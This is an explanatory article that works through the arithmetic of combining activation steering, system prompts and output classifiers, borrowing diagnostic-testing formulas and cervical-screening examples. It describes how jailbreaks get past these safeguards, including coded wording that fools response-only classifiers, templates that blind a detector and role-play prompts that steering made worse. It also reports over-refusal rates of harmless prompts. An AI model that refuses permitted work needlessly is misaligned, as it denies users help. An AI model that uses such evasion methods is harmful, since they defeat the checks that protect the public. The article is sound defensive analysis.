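# Combining steering with output classifiers: the arithmetic of misses, false alarms and cost

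## What steering, output classifiers and screening tests are

A company that runs a language model can try to stop harmful text at two points. It can steer the model, which means changing how the model generates an answer while writing it. It can also add an output classifier, which is a second model or a simple rule that reads each finished response and decides whether to deliver or block it. Both kinds of tool come with published error rates, but a developer who uses one of each will also want to know how much harmful text gets past the two together and how many harmless requests are wrongly affected, which neither publication reports.

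Vets and doctors also have to decide how to combine results when they run two tests for one disease. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* explains that in an eradication programme the more serious mistake is an infected animal that tests negative, while elsewhere it can be a healthy one that tests positive. How the tester combines the results determines which mistake becomes rarer. The statistics carry over to language models, but steering complicates them because it changes the text that the classifier then examines, rather than testing it.

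### Forms of steering

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and on the way to each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in one layer after another. Activation steering adds something to those numbers. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, write the usual form as

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, r is a "refusal direction" and λ sets how hard to push. To find r, a developer collects prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, averages the activations at each prompt's last token within each group, and subtracts the answered group's average from the refused group's. In this form, steering acts on every request, so a question about who created Superman gets the same push as a question about bombs, and the model refuses some harmless questions.

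Several methods try to avoid steering harmless prompts. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which compares the prompt's activations with a second, "condition" vector during the model's first pass over the prompt. If the match crosses a threshold, CAST adds the refusal direction at every token from then on. CAST checks only once, so if the prompt looks harmless, the answer goes unsteered even if it becomes harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes two related methods. SafeSwitch turns steering on when a small detector finds signs of harm in the model's internal states, and AdaSteer varies the strength of the steering from prompt to prompt. AlphaSteer, which has no switch, multiplies h by a matrix trained to produce a result close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for malicious ones.

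Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much a detector helps. For each of four small open models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. They then had another model write variants with the same intent, as well as harmless neighbours that shared the wording or the structure. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbours not refused.

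| Model | No steering | Always-on steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

The detector saves many harmless answers but gives up some protection. This trade-off isn't inevitable. On Gemma 4B, AdaSteer beat both methods in the table, with 87.6% and 86.7%. The harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary traffic, but they do show damage that a general ability test can miss. CAST lowered Llama 8B's score by only 0.07 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but by 26.3 points on the harmless prompts.

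Steering can also act a step later, on the choice of the next token. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both need an estimate V, for each candidate token, of the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model writes that token next. Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by e raised to the power λV and rescales, which makes safer tokens more likely relative to riskier ones. Filtering removes every token whose V falls below a cutoff and keeps the proportions among the rest. Suppose the model has two candidates, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and safety estimates 0.3 and 0.9. Reweighting with λ = 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.31 and 0.69, while a filter with its cutoff at 0.5 removes the first token. Reweighting acts on every request, whereas the filter checks every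 token but changes nothing until an estimate drops below the cutoff.

The simplest form of steering is a system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. Most of these instructions apply to every request. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the prompts behind the company's Claude apps, and the April 2026 entry for Claude Opus 4.7 includes standing instructions not to give technical details that could help someone make a weapon. The same entry mentions reminders that Anthropic may send when a user's message "has triggered a classifier". These reminders are also a form of conditional steering, using words instead of vectors.

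A safety prompt mostly makes a model readier to refuse, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt and estimated the two effects separately. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Their ability to discriminate, measured as d′, changed much less and in no consistent direction. If d′ stays at 2.4, a value within the range found, the average shift in readiness raises refusals from 74% to about 82% of unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% of safe ones. The three proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding rests mainly on the ten open models.

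In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a steering prompt that asked models to consider potential harm before responding made all three models tested safer, but raised GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless, sensitive-sounding queries from 2.3% to 13.3%. A prompt that works on one model may also fail on another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety prompt called Self-Reminder on several older open models. Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance of unsafe queries fell from 7.5% to 3.0%, while Qwen2 7B's rose from 15.0% to 18.5%. An error rate for steering therefore applies only to a particular method and model, and a developer who changes the model needs to measure it again.

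### Forms of output classifier

Most output classifiers give each response a score, which is higher the more harmful the response appears. The system blocks responses that score above a threshold and delivers the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful responses but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the rates of misses and false alarms, weighting false alarms on harmless traffic most heavily.

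One common form of classifier is the guard model, a separate language model trained to judge text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of them, trained on more than 1.19 million labelled examples. They label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, while other classifiers return a score. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so the choice of mode works as a threshold with two settings. One version judges the complete response, and another judges each token as it appears, which lets the system cut off an answer midway.

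The other form is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's own activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts it with a "text monitor", a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. A probe needs much less computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on prompts, so the error rates would need to be measured again for outputs.

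Anthropic now uses both forms together. Its first generation of classifiers judged prompts and responses separately. According to Anthropic, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Attackers then found they could have the model write in a private code, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which a classifier that reads only the response is unlikely to catch. The newer system from Cunningham and colleagues reads the response together with the prompt. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the guard model's scores.

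A probe counts as an output classifier when its score determines whether a response is sent. It can also trigger conditional steering or supply the estimate V that a token filter needs.

### The two-by-two table

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented service that generates 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 would be harmful without safeguards. Its steering method fails on 20% of those 1,000 and turns 0.5% of the harmless responses into refusals or useless answers. Its classifier misses 10% of harmful responses and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented to keep the sums easy, although 0.1% is also the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers.

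Switch the steering off for the moment and let the classifier read all million responses. Diagnostic testing sorts the results into a table, with the truth down the side and the verdict along the top:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that it passes, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, 998,001 out of 999,000, or 99.9%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. The base rate doesn't depend on the classifier's verdicts. It is the share of all responses that would be harmful if no safeguard acted, here 1,000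 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%, which matches the false-alarm rate only by coincidence.

Sensitivity, specificity and their complements are each calculated within a single row of the table, so they don't change merely because harmful requests become ten times as common. The probability that a flagged response is harmful depends heavily on the base rate, because it is calculated from the "flagged" column.

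Published error rates often use a different denominator. Canesse and colleagues used a guard model called WildGuard to recognise refusals and checked it against human labels on 202 responses. It missed 11 of the 78 refusals and misclassified 4 of the other 124 responses as refusals. The paper reports these as 5.4% false negatives and 2.0% false positives, both as shares of all 202 responses. The miss rate, as a share of actual refusals, is 14.1%, and the false-alarm rate, as a share of non-refusals, is 3.2%. A developer who used 5.4% as the miss rate would underestimate it by a factor of more than two.

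The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* summarises performance with F1 scores, which are harder to use because they blend the two error rates and depend on the mix of cases in the test. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same figure plus all the misses and false alarms. The invented classifier scores 0.62 on its million responses, but it would score 0.95 on a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate. An F1 score alone is therefore not enough to work out the two rates that a pipeline calculation needs.

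Steering has to be measured differently because it flags nothing, and a harmful answer it prevented leaves no trace in the output. The steering failure rate is the number of harmful responses with steering divided by the number without it, so a developer has to run the same requests with and without steering to measure it. In the invented service, 200 of the 1,000 harmful responses remain, a rate of 20%. The token filter of Einbinder and colleagues lowered the share of harmful answers from 16% to 6.5% on one set of prompts and from 24% to 6.5% on another, failure rates of 41% and 27%. The same Llama model labelled the filter's training data and graded its results, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

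The invented steering method spoils 4,995 of 999,000 harmless responses, or 0.5%. Einbinder and colleagues use a broader measure that counts every safe answer the filter alters. The settings behind their two results allowed it to alter up to 45% and 85% of safe answers. Many altered answers may be just as good as the originals, so these percentages can't replace the 0.5% in the example, which counts only the answers that steering ruined.

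## How steering and a classifier combine into one pipeline

In the invented service, the model writes each answer with steering on, and the classifier then reads the answer. The formula for two tests "in series" would usually give the wrong result here, even though one stage follows the other, because "in series" often refers to a rule for combining two verdicts, whatever their order.

### Order in time and the decision rule

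*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate choices for a clinic that has two tests for one infection. The clinic can run both tests at once, or wait for one result before deciding whether to run the other. It also has to decide what to conclude when the results disagree. Under the either-stage rule, which doctors call "believe the positive", one positive result is enough for a diagnosis. Under the confirmation rule, or "believe the negative", both tests must be positive.

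Each rule works whether the two tests are given together or in steps. A clinic that tests in steps can follow the either-stage rule by giving the second test only to people whose first result was negative, or the confirmation rule by giving it only to people whose first result was positive. Testing in steps uses fewer tests and produces the same diagnoses as giving everyone both.

The accuracy of each rule is easy to derive if the tests make their mistakes independently. This means that, among infected people, the second test misses the same share whether or not the first test missed them, and that the same holds for false alarms among healthy people. Write Se₁ and Se₂ for the two sensitivities and Sp₁ and Sp₂ for the two specificities. Under the either-stage rule, an infected person goes undiagnosed only if both tests miss the infection, and a healthy person avoids a diagnosis only if both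 tests are negative. So

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)

specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂

Under the confirmation rule, an infected person needs two positive results to get a diagnosis, and a healthy person gets one only if both tests are wrong:

sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Pokharel and colleagues worked through an example with a rapid Covid test (sensitivity 70%, specificity 97%) and a laboratory PCR test (90% and 98%). The table shows the results for 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom are infected.

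| Tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infected people missed | Healthy people diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone | 70% | 97% | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| PCR alone | 90% | 98% | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Both, either-stage rule | 97% | 95.06% | 600 | 3,952 |
| Both, confirmation rule | 63% | 99.94% | 7,400 | 48 |

The two rules produce opposite kinds of error from the same pair of tests. When the tests are run affects only the workload. If the clinic uses PCR only to confirm positive rapid tests, it needs 16,400 PCR tests instead of 100,000.

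Some sources use "serial" to describe the timing of tests, and others use it for the rule that combines their results. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, use "serial testing" to mean that earlier results determine whether a patient takes a later test. Epitools' online calculator, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, uses "series" for the confirmation rule and "parallel" for the either-stage rule. Similarly, Balayla (2020), in *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests*, starts from a run of "serial positive tests", each confirming the one before. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* avoids the confusion by listing both rules under both timings. In practice, tests in sequence often follow the either-stage rule. For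 example, Thompson (2003), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*, analysed repeated blood tests for prostate cancer in which one positive result at any visit made the overall result positive.

Steering followed by blocking also follows the either-stage rule. A harmful response reaches the user only if steering fails to prevent it and the classifier then fails to block it. The classifier can block a response on its own.

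Using the wrong formula can make it look as if adding steering to the classifier increases leaks. Suppose a developer uses the Epitools formula for tests in series, entering steering as a test with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and the classifier as one with 90% and 99.9%. The combined sensitivity is then 72%, which would mean 280 leaks among the 1,000 harmful responses, compared with 100 for the classifier alone, and only about 5 needless losses. If the two stages fail independently, the service actually has 20 leaks and about 5,989 needless losses.

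Some pipelines do follow the confirmation rule. In one such design, a lightweight classifier passes its flags to a more compute-intensive one, which must agree before the system blocks anything. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* extends both pairs of formulas to any number of tests. Under the either-stage rule, the pipeline's miss rate is the product of the stages' miss rates, and its specificity is the product of their specificities.

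### Steering as a treatment

Steering is closer to a treatment than to a test, although modeling it as a test with 80% sensitivity gives the right count in this example. When a vet medicates a herd and then tests it, only the second step is a test. The medicine lowers the number of infected animals before the vet tests the herd.

A developer can't apply the confirmation rule to steering and a classifier, because steering is a treatment and produces no flag for the classifier to confirm.

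Steering also changes the text that the classifier checks, much like a treatment that changes a patient's blood before a test. Pokharel and colleagues point out that two tests of the same blood sample, by contrast, can run in either order without affecting their combined accuracy. The classifier checks only the steered answer, so its miss rate on ordinary harmful text may not apply to the harmful text that remains after steering. The pipeline calculation needs the conditional miss rate, which is the share of those remaining harmful responses that the classifier passes.

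Steering can also make a model's answers more harmful. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested steering on several small open models against different kinds of jailbreaks. Like CAST, their system adds a refusal direction only if a detector flags the prompt. On Mistral 7B, with jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character, this raised the share of harmful answers from 63.5% to 78.0%. Steering must therefore have turned a safe answer into a harmful one on at least 14.5% of these prompts.

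The steering failure rate in that case is 78.0 divided by 63.5, or 123%. A test's miss rate can't exceed 100% because a test can't add infections to the sample, but steering can add harmful answers. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the rise to answers that begin by refusing, then slip back into character and comply. They saw the same pattern on Falcon-Mamba 7B, where steering helped overall: 169 of 200 steered answers to these jailbreaks opened with a disclaimer, yet 30.0% of the answers were harmful. The direction of steering also matters. On another model, RWKV-6, a random direction of the same size as the refusal direction raised the harmful share from 47.5% to 82.5%, and nearly all of the text remained coherent.

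All of these results come from prompts that someone wrote to get harmful answers. On ordinary traffic, even a very rare side effect could matter, because harmless responses vastly outnumber harmful ones. If steering turned 1 in 10,000 of the invented service's 999,000 harmless responses harmful, it would create about 100 new harmful responses. A developer who tested steering only on the 1,000 requests that originally produced harm would never see them. The failure rate therefore has to count every harmful response under steering, including the new ones:

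steering failure rate = (harmful responses that remain + new harmful responses) ÷ harmful responses without steering

The 200 harmful responses in the running example include both those that remained after steering and the new ones. If the 200 counted only those that remained, the 100 new ones would raise the failure rate from 20% to 30%.

Steering can also produce text that is neither harmful nor useful. When Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba, an automated judge scored 100% of the model's answers to jailbreaks as harmful, but only 9.5% were coherent. Most of the rest were repetitive nonsense that the judge misclassified as compliance. A failure rate calculated from those scores would overstate how often the steered model produces harmful text.

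### Leaks and needless losses

The leak rate is the share of all responses that are harmful and reach the user. It starts from the base rate. Steering leaves a fraction of that harm in place, equal to its failure rate, and the classifier passes a fraction of what remains, equal to its conditional miss rate:

leak rate = base rate × steering failure rate × conditional miss rate

In the invented service, the first two terms give a residual base rate of 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%, or 200 harmful responses per million. If the classifier's general miss rate of 10% also holds for these responses, 20 get through.

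For needless losses, the calculation starts from a harmless request. The user gets a proper answer only if steering leaves the answer usable and the classifier lets it through. With independent errors, the share of harmless requests that fail is

needless loss = 1 − (1 − steering's spoil rate)(1 − false-alarm rate)

This is 1 − 0.995 × 0.999, or 0.5995%. Multiplied by 999,000 harmless requests, it comes to about 5,989.

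| Safeguards | Leaks | Needless losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Steering alone | 200 | 4,995 |
| Classifier alone | 100 | 999 |
| Both, with independent errors | 20 | about 5,989 |

The total for both safeguards is about 5 lower than the sum of 4,995 and 999, because the classifier flags about 5 answers that steering has already spoiled, and each of those counts only once.

The needless-loss figure hardly depends on the assumption that the two stages err independently. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the sum of the separate false-alarm rates as an upper bound on the combined rate under the either-stage rule, however the errors overlap. The combined rate also can't fall below the larger of the two. The service will therefore have between 4,995 and 5,994 needless losses, provided steering doesn't change how often the classifier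 flags harmless text. The leak figure depends much more on independence. If the responses that get past steering are also hard for the classifier to catch, and it misses half of them, the service has 100 leaks instead of 20.

Each rate in these formulas is also an average over the requests the service receives. On Falcon-Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan's steering reduced harmful answers from 98.0% to 5.0% for jailbreaks that dictate how the answer begins, from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framings and from 81.5% to 30.0% for role-play. Dividing the rate after steering by the rate before gives failure rates of 5%, 19% and 37%. If attackers switched from dictated openings to role-play, the failure rate would rise about sevenfold with the same model and steering.

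### Steering triggered by a detector

Conditional steering contains a test, since a detector decides which prompts to steer. Its error rates therefore depend on both the detector and the steering. Let D be the share of harm-producing requests that the detector flags, and r the share of those flagged requests that still get a harmful answer after steering. Let F be the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, and g the share of those whose answers steering spoils. If the system leaves other requests alone,

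steering failure rate = (1 − D) + D × r

spoil rate = F × g

The running example's figures could come from a detector that flags 900 of the 1,000 harm-producing requests, followed by steering that fails on 100 of those 900. The 100 requests that the detector misses also produce harmful answers, for a total of 200. The detector could also flag 1% of harmless requests and steering could spoil the answers to half of those, so 0.5% of harmless requests would get spoiled answers.

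A developer with such a detector could skip steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the detector flags a prompt, which makes r 0 and g 1. In the example, this would cut the harmful responses left for the classifier from 200 to 100, but raise the requests lost before the classifier from 4,995 to 9,990. Steering has an advantage over a fixed refusal only if it rescues a good share of the false alarms.

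Bosco and Srinivasan compared steering with a fixed refusal on harmless prompts that look harmful, using the same detector for both. The unprotected model already refused 32.5% of these prompts, and the detector wrongly flagged 21%. The overall refusal rate rose to 47.5% with the fixed refusal and to 46.3% with steering. Steering did little better because the steered model still refused 94% of the wrongly flagged prompts. Both methods reduced the jailbreak success rate in this comparison from 100% to 0%.

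With g so close to 1, the spoil rate is nearly the same as the detector's false-alarm rate. The screening results therefore depend on the detector, and steering is in effect a complicated way to print a refusal. Adjusting the steering strength didn't help, because weaker steering failed to stop the attacks and stronger steering garbled the text. On an easier set of harmless prompts, both methods matched the unprotected model's refusal rate of 2.0%, but this result is less informative because Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the detector on harmless prompts of the same kind.

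The paper mainly examines whether models with different architectures represent refusal in the same way, and it doesn't present its system as a better defence than a fixed refusal. The comparison covers only one detector and one steering method, so one that steers more gently on false alarms could still do better.

The detector greatly reduced false refusals compared with steering every prompt. On Falcon-Mamba, always-on steering refused 86.0% of harmless but alarming prompts. With the detector, the rate was 12.0%, the same as for the unprotected model, although these prompts again resembled the detector's training data. For each of the three kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmful answers was the same with the detector as with always-on steering. The detector therefore probably flagged nearly all of the jailbreaks, and the remaining harmful answers, including the 30.0% under role-play,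 were failures of steering. Giving every flagged prompt a fixed refusal would probably have prevented most of them.

An attacker who knows about the detector will try to evade it. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, text optimised against always-on steering failed outright, but text optimised against the detector and steering together raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. On RWKV-6, a well-known jailbreak template cut the share of harmful prompts that the detector flagged from 100% to zero. On several models, detectors trained only on plain prompts also flagged every harmless prompt that came in a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training data fixed this in all but one case. D and F can therefore depend as much on a request's wording as on its content.

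Adding an output classifier to conditional steering leaves the decision rule unchanged. Harmful output leaks only if the detector and steering together fail to prevent it and the classifier passes it. The leak formula still applies, with (1 − D) + D × r as the steering failure rate.

### Detecting, rolling back and regenerating

A classifier can also trigger steering after the model has started to answer. In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a system that holds back the most recent 40 tokens of an answer in a buffer while a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and generates a replacement, making up to five attempts while the user sees only a delay. In the version that worked best, the model fills the buffer with a short self-criticism beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized",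 which steers the rest of the answer.

Regenerating seems as safe as blocking, since the system never delivers a draft that the guard has flagged. But each new draft is another chance for the guard to miss something. Consider a simpler system that discards the whole answer and starts again. Suppose each draft is harmful with probability h, the classifier catches a harmful draft with probability d, and there are no false alarms. On any attempt, the system delivers a harmful draft with probability h(1 − d) and tries again with probability hd. With unlimited retries, the probability of a leak is

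h(1 − d) × [1 + hd + (hd)² + …] = h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd)

A system that blocked the first flagged draft would leak h(1 − d). With h = 0.5 and d = 0.9, blocking leaks 5%, one retry followed by a block leaks 7.25%, and unlimited retries leak 9.1%. But retrying also gets more users a safe answer. Blocking delivers one to 50% of requests and returns nothing for 45%, while unlimited retries deliver one to 90.9%.

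The difference is negligible for ordinary requests. If h is 0.1%, retries raise the leak rate by less than a thousandth of its value. The difference is largest for the requests a developer worries about most. If a jailbreak produces a harmful draft 90% of the time, blocking leaks a harmful response 9% of the time, and unlimited retries leak one 47% of the time.

Steering the retries removes most of this extra risk. Suppose the first draft is harmful with probability 0.5, but steering lowers the probability to 0.05 for every later draft. With unlimited retries, about 5.2% of requests then end in a harmful answer, barely more than with blocking, and nearly all the others get a safe answer.

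The formula assumes that every draft is equally likely to be harmful and that the classifier's verdicts are independent of each other. Drafts for the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, which could make retries more or less dangerous. Suppose half of all prompts always produce harmful drafts and the other half never do. The average h is still 0.5 and blocking still leaks 5% of requests, but with unlimited retries every prompt in the harmful half eventually gets a draft past the classifier, so 50% of requests leak. If the classifier instead gives the same verdict on every draft for a prompt, retrying gives it no new chance to miss, and the leak rate stays at 5%. Limiting retries and then blocking is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which pattern applies.

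The results for CARE suggest that simply resampling helps little. Hu and colleagues tested CARE on Qwen2.5-7B with prompts from a public safety dataset. Without intervention, 12.28% of responses were harmful. The table compares three ways of refilling the buffer after a flag. The quality score is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the answer better than its own.

| After a flag | Harmful responses | Quality score | Average wait in tokens |
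|---|---|---|---|
| Generate again as normal | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| Steer away from an unsafe model's choices | 4.57% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Write a self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

If every draft had the same 12.28% chance of being harmful, the retry formula would give 10.06% only if the guard caught about 20% of harmful drafts. More plausibly, the drafts weren't independent. Some prompts produce harm far more often than others, and CARE replaces only the buffer, so each retry continues from the same opening. With a smaller buffer of 20 tokens, the harmful share stayed at around 4.5% even with self-criticism and a limit of up to 28 retries. Independent drafts could also produce a plateau, because retries can't remove the harmful drafts that the guard misses. But enlarging the buffer, with only one retry, cut the harmful share to about 1%. A larger buffer gives the guard more text to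 judge and lets the model back up further, and either could explain the improvement.

Using the guard as a trigger also limited the damage to quality. When Hu and colleagues applied the second method in the table to the whole of every answer, 6.55% of responses were still harmful and the quality score fell almost to zero. They also tried a variant that needs less compute because it rolls back once, steers the rest of the answer and stops checking. At full strength, it left 3.54% of responses harmful, compared with 4.57% for repeated checks, but quality fell further, to 45.4.

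The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a later test of CARE with a guard that labels each token as it appears. The test used Qwen3-4B with the same 40-token buffer and limit of five retries. When the model answered directly, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. When it reasoned before answering, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the average wait was 101 tokens instead of 70. Quality scores improved in both modes.

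Those safety figures come from a large Qwen model acting as judge. WildGuard, judging the same two setups, rated 64.7% of direct answers safe before and 95.7% after. With reasoning, the shares were 59.0% and 88.9%. For direct answers, the whole detect-and-regenerate process therefore has a failure rate of 27% according to the Qwen judge and 12% according to WildGuard. Putting these two figures into the leak formula gives leak rates that differ by a factor of more than two, before any assumption about the classifier.

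## How the base rate changes what a flag means

In the invented service, 47% of the responses that the classifier flags are harmful without steering, and about 15% are harmful with it. The classifier's threshold and error rates are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the harmful responses that steering prevents.

### Positive predictive value

The share of flagged responses that are harmful is the classifier's positive predictive value. Machine-learning papers usually call it precision. Bayes' rule gives it in terms of three numbers: the base rate π, the sensitivity Se and the false-alarm rate F. Out of all responses, a share Se × π are harmful and flagged, and a share F × (1 − π) are harmless and flagged, so

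positive predictive value = Se × π ÷ [Se × π + F × (1 − π)]

When steering is on, π is the residual base rate.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,899 | about 1,180 |
| Positive predictive value | 47.4% | 15.3% |

Steering removes four-fifths of the correct flags but none of the false alarms, which come from the large number of harmless responses. This calculation assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on steered and unsteered text.

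Before the classifier runs, the odds that an unsteered response is harmful are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by Se ÷ F, which is 900 here, so they become 900 to 999. Steering divides the starting odds by about five, so it also divides the odds after a flag by about five. More effective steering would lower the share of correct flags further, to 4.3% if steering failed on only 5% of harmful responses.

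Balayla derives a "prevalence threshold", a base rate below which a test's predictive value falls steeply. For the invented classifier, this threshold is about 3.2%, at which 97% of flags would be correct. The service's base rate is about 30 times lower than that without steering and 160 times lower with it.

### Human review and account penalties

If people review every flag, steering cuts their workload from 1,899 responses to about 1,180. But a reviewer now reads 6.6 flagged responses for each harmful one, up from 2.1. A manager who watches only that ratio might conclude that the classifier has gotten worse and raise its threshold, which would let more harmful responses through.

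Reviewers may also get worse at spotting harm when they rarely see any. *Productive or Transforming?*, a review of cervical screening tests, describes a similar risk in which abnormal cells may become too rare for the people reading the slides to detect reliably.

Penalizing accounts is riskier. Suppose the service suspends an account after one flag, and every flag comes from a different account. Without steering, it suspends 900 users who received harmful responses and 999 who didn't. With steering, it suspends 180 and about 1,000. The number of wrongful suspensions is almost the same, but they now make up 85% of the total. The service also becomes less able to identify the users whose requests would have produced the 800 harmful responses that steering prevented.

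A service with conditional steering could instead penalise users whose prompts trigger the steering detector. That would catch more of the people making harmful requests, but the detector also has false alarms. In the earlier example, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harm-producing requests and 1% of the harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags are correct.

Waiting for a second flag helps if false alarms are independent. A user who receives 100 harmless responses has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.5% chance of two or more. However, false alarms probably cluster, so repeated flags are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. For example, a nurse who often asks about overdoses could collect several false flags in a week.

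### Cervical screening after vaccination

Doctors saw the same drop in predictive value when women vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, reached screening age. The vaccine prevents many of the precancerous lesions that screening is meant to detect. In cytology, the traditional test, a specialist examines cervical cells under a microscope, and a tissue sample then confirms or rules out a lesion.

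Modelling had predicted that vaccination would lower the predictive value of cytology. Lei, Ploner and colleagues confirmed this in 153,250 Swedish women screened at age 23 (*Impact of HPV vaccination on cervical screening performance*, 2020). The last two columns below give the share of abnormal results that led to a confirmed high-grade lesion.

| Age at first vaccine dose | Screened women with a confirmed lesion | After a high-grade result | After a low-grade result |
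|---|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 3.8% | 69.9% | 18.9% |
| 17 to 22 | 2.3% | 64.9% | 12.8% |
| Under 17 | 1.5% | 57.4% | 9.3% |

A change in how Sweden followed up low-grade results may explain part of the fall in the last column. The fall in the high-grade column remained after Lei and colleagues adjusted for year of birth.

The effect appears even when only some people are vaccinated. *Impact of a national HPV vaccination programme for preadolescent girls* (Irzaldy, Jerman and colleagues, 2024) compared Slovenian women born just before and just after the cut-off for a programme that reached about half of the eligible girls. High-grade lesions were 42% less common in the younger group, and the predictive value of cytology was 26.8%, compared with 39.0% in the older group.

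An American study shows that predictive value follows how common the disease is, rather than vaccination itself. Teoh, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults*, examined the records of 46,988 patients. Among unvaccinated patients, 1.9% had a high-grade lesion or cancer, and the predictive value was 21.3%. Among fully vaccinated patients who had started before age 21, the figures were 1.4% and 11.9%. Among those who had started later, they were 3.0% and 30.7%, both higher than for unvaccinated patients. The vaccine works less well after exposure to the virus, and people vaccinated late may already have been at higher risk.

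Rebolj, Brentnall and Cuschieri (2024), in *Predictable changes in the accuracy of human papillomavirus tests after vaccination*, give a formula for the change. If prevention reduces the number of cases to a fraction q of what it was and the number of positive tests to a fraction p, and sensitivity stays the same, then

new predictive value = old predictive value × q ÷ p

For the invented service, q is the steering failure rate, 0.2, and p is 1,180 ÷ 1,899, or 0.62. Multiplying 47.4% by 0.2 ÷ 0.62 gives 15.3% again. A developer can use this formula without knowing the classifier's false-alarm rate.

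The assumption about sensitivity matters more for missed cases than for predictive value. Rebolj and colleagues point out that infections in vaccinated women may involve less virus, which would make them harder to detect. In their hypothetical example, 400 of 100,000 women would develop cancer without vaccination or screening, and a screening test with 95% sensitivity misses 20 of them. A vaccine that prevents 70% of cancers reduces the misses to 6. If the test's sensitivity also falls to 85%, it misses 18, almost as many as before vaccination. Similarly, a high conditional miss rate could cancel much of the benefit of steering.

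### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

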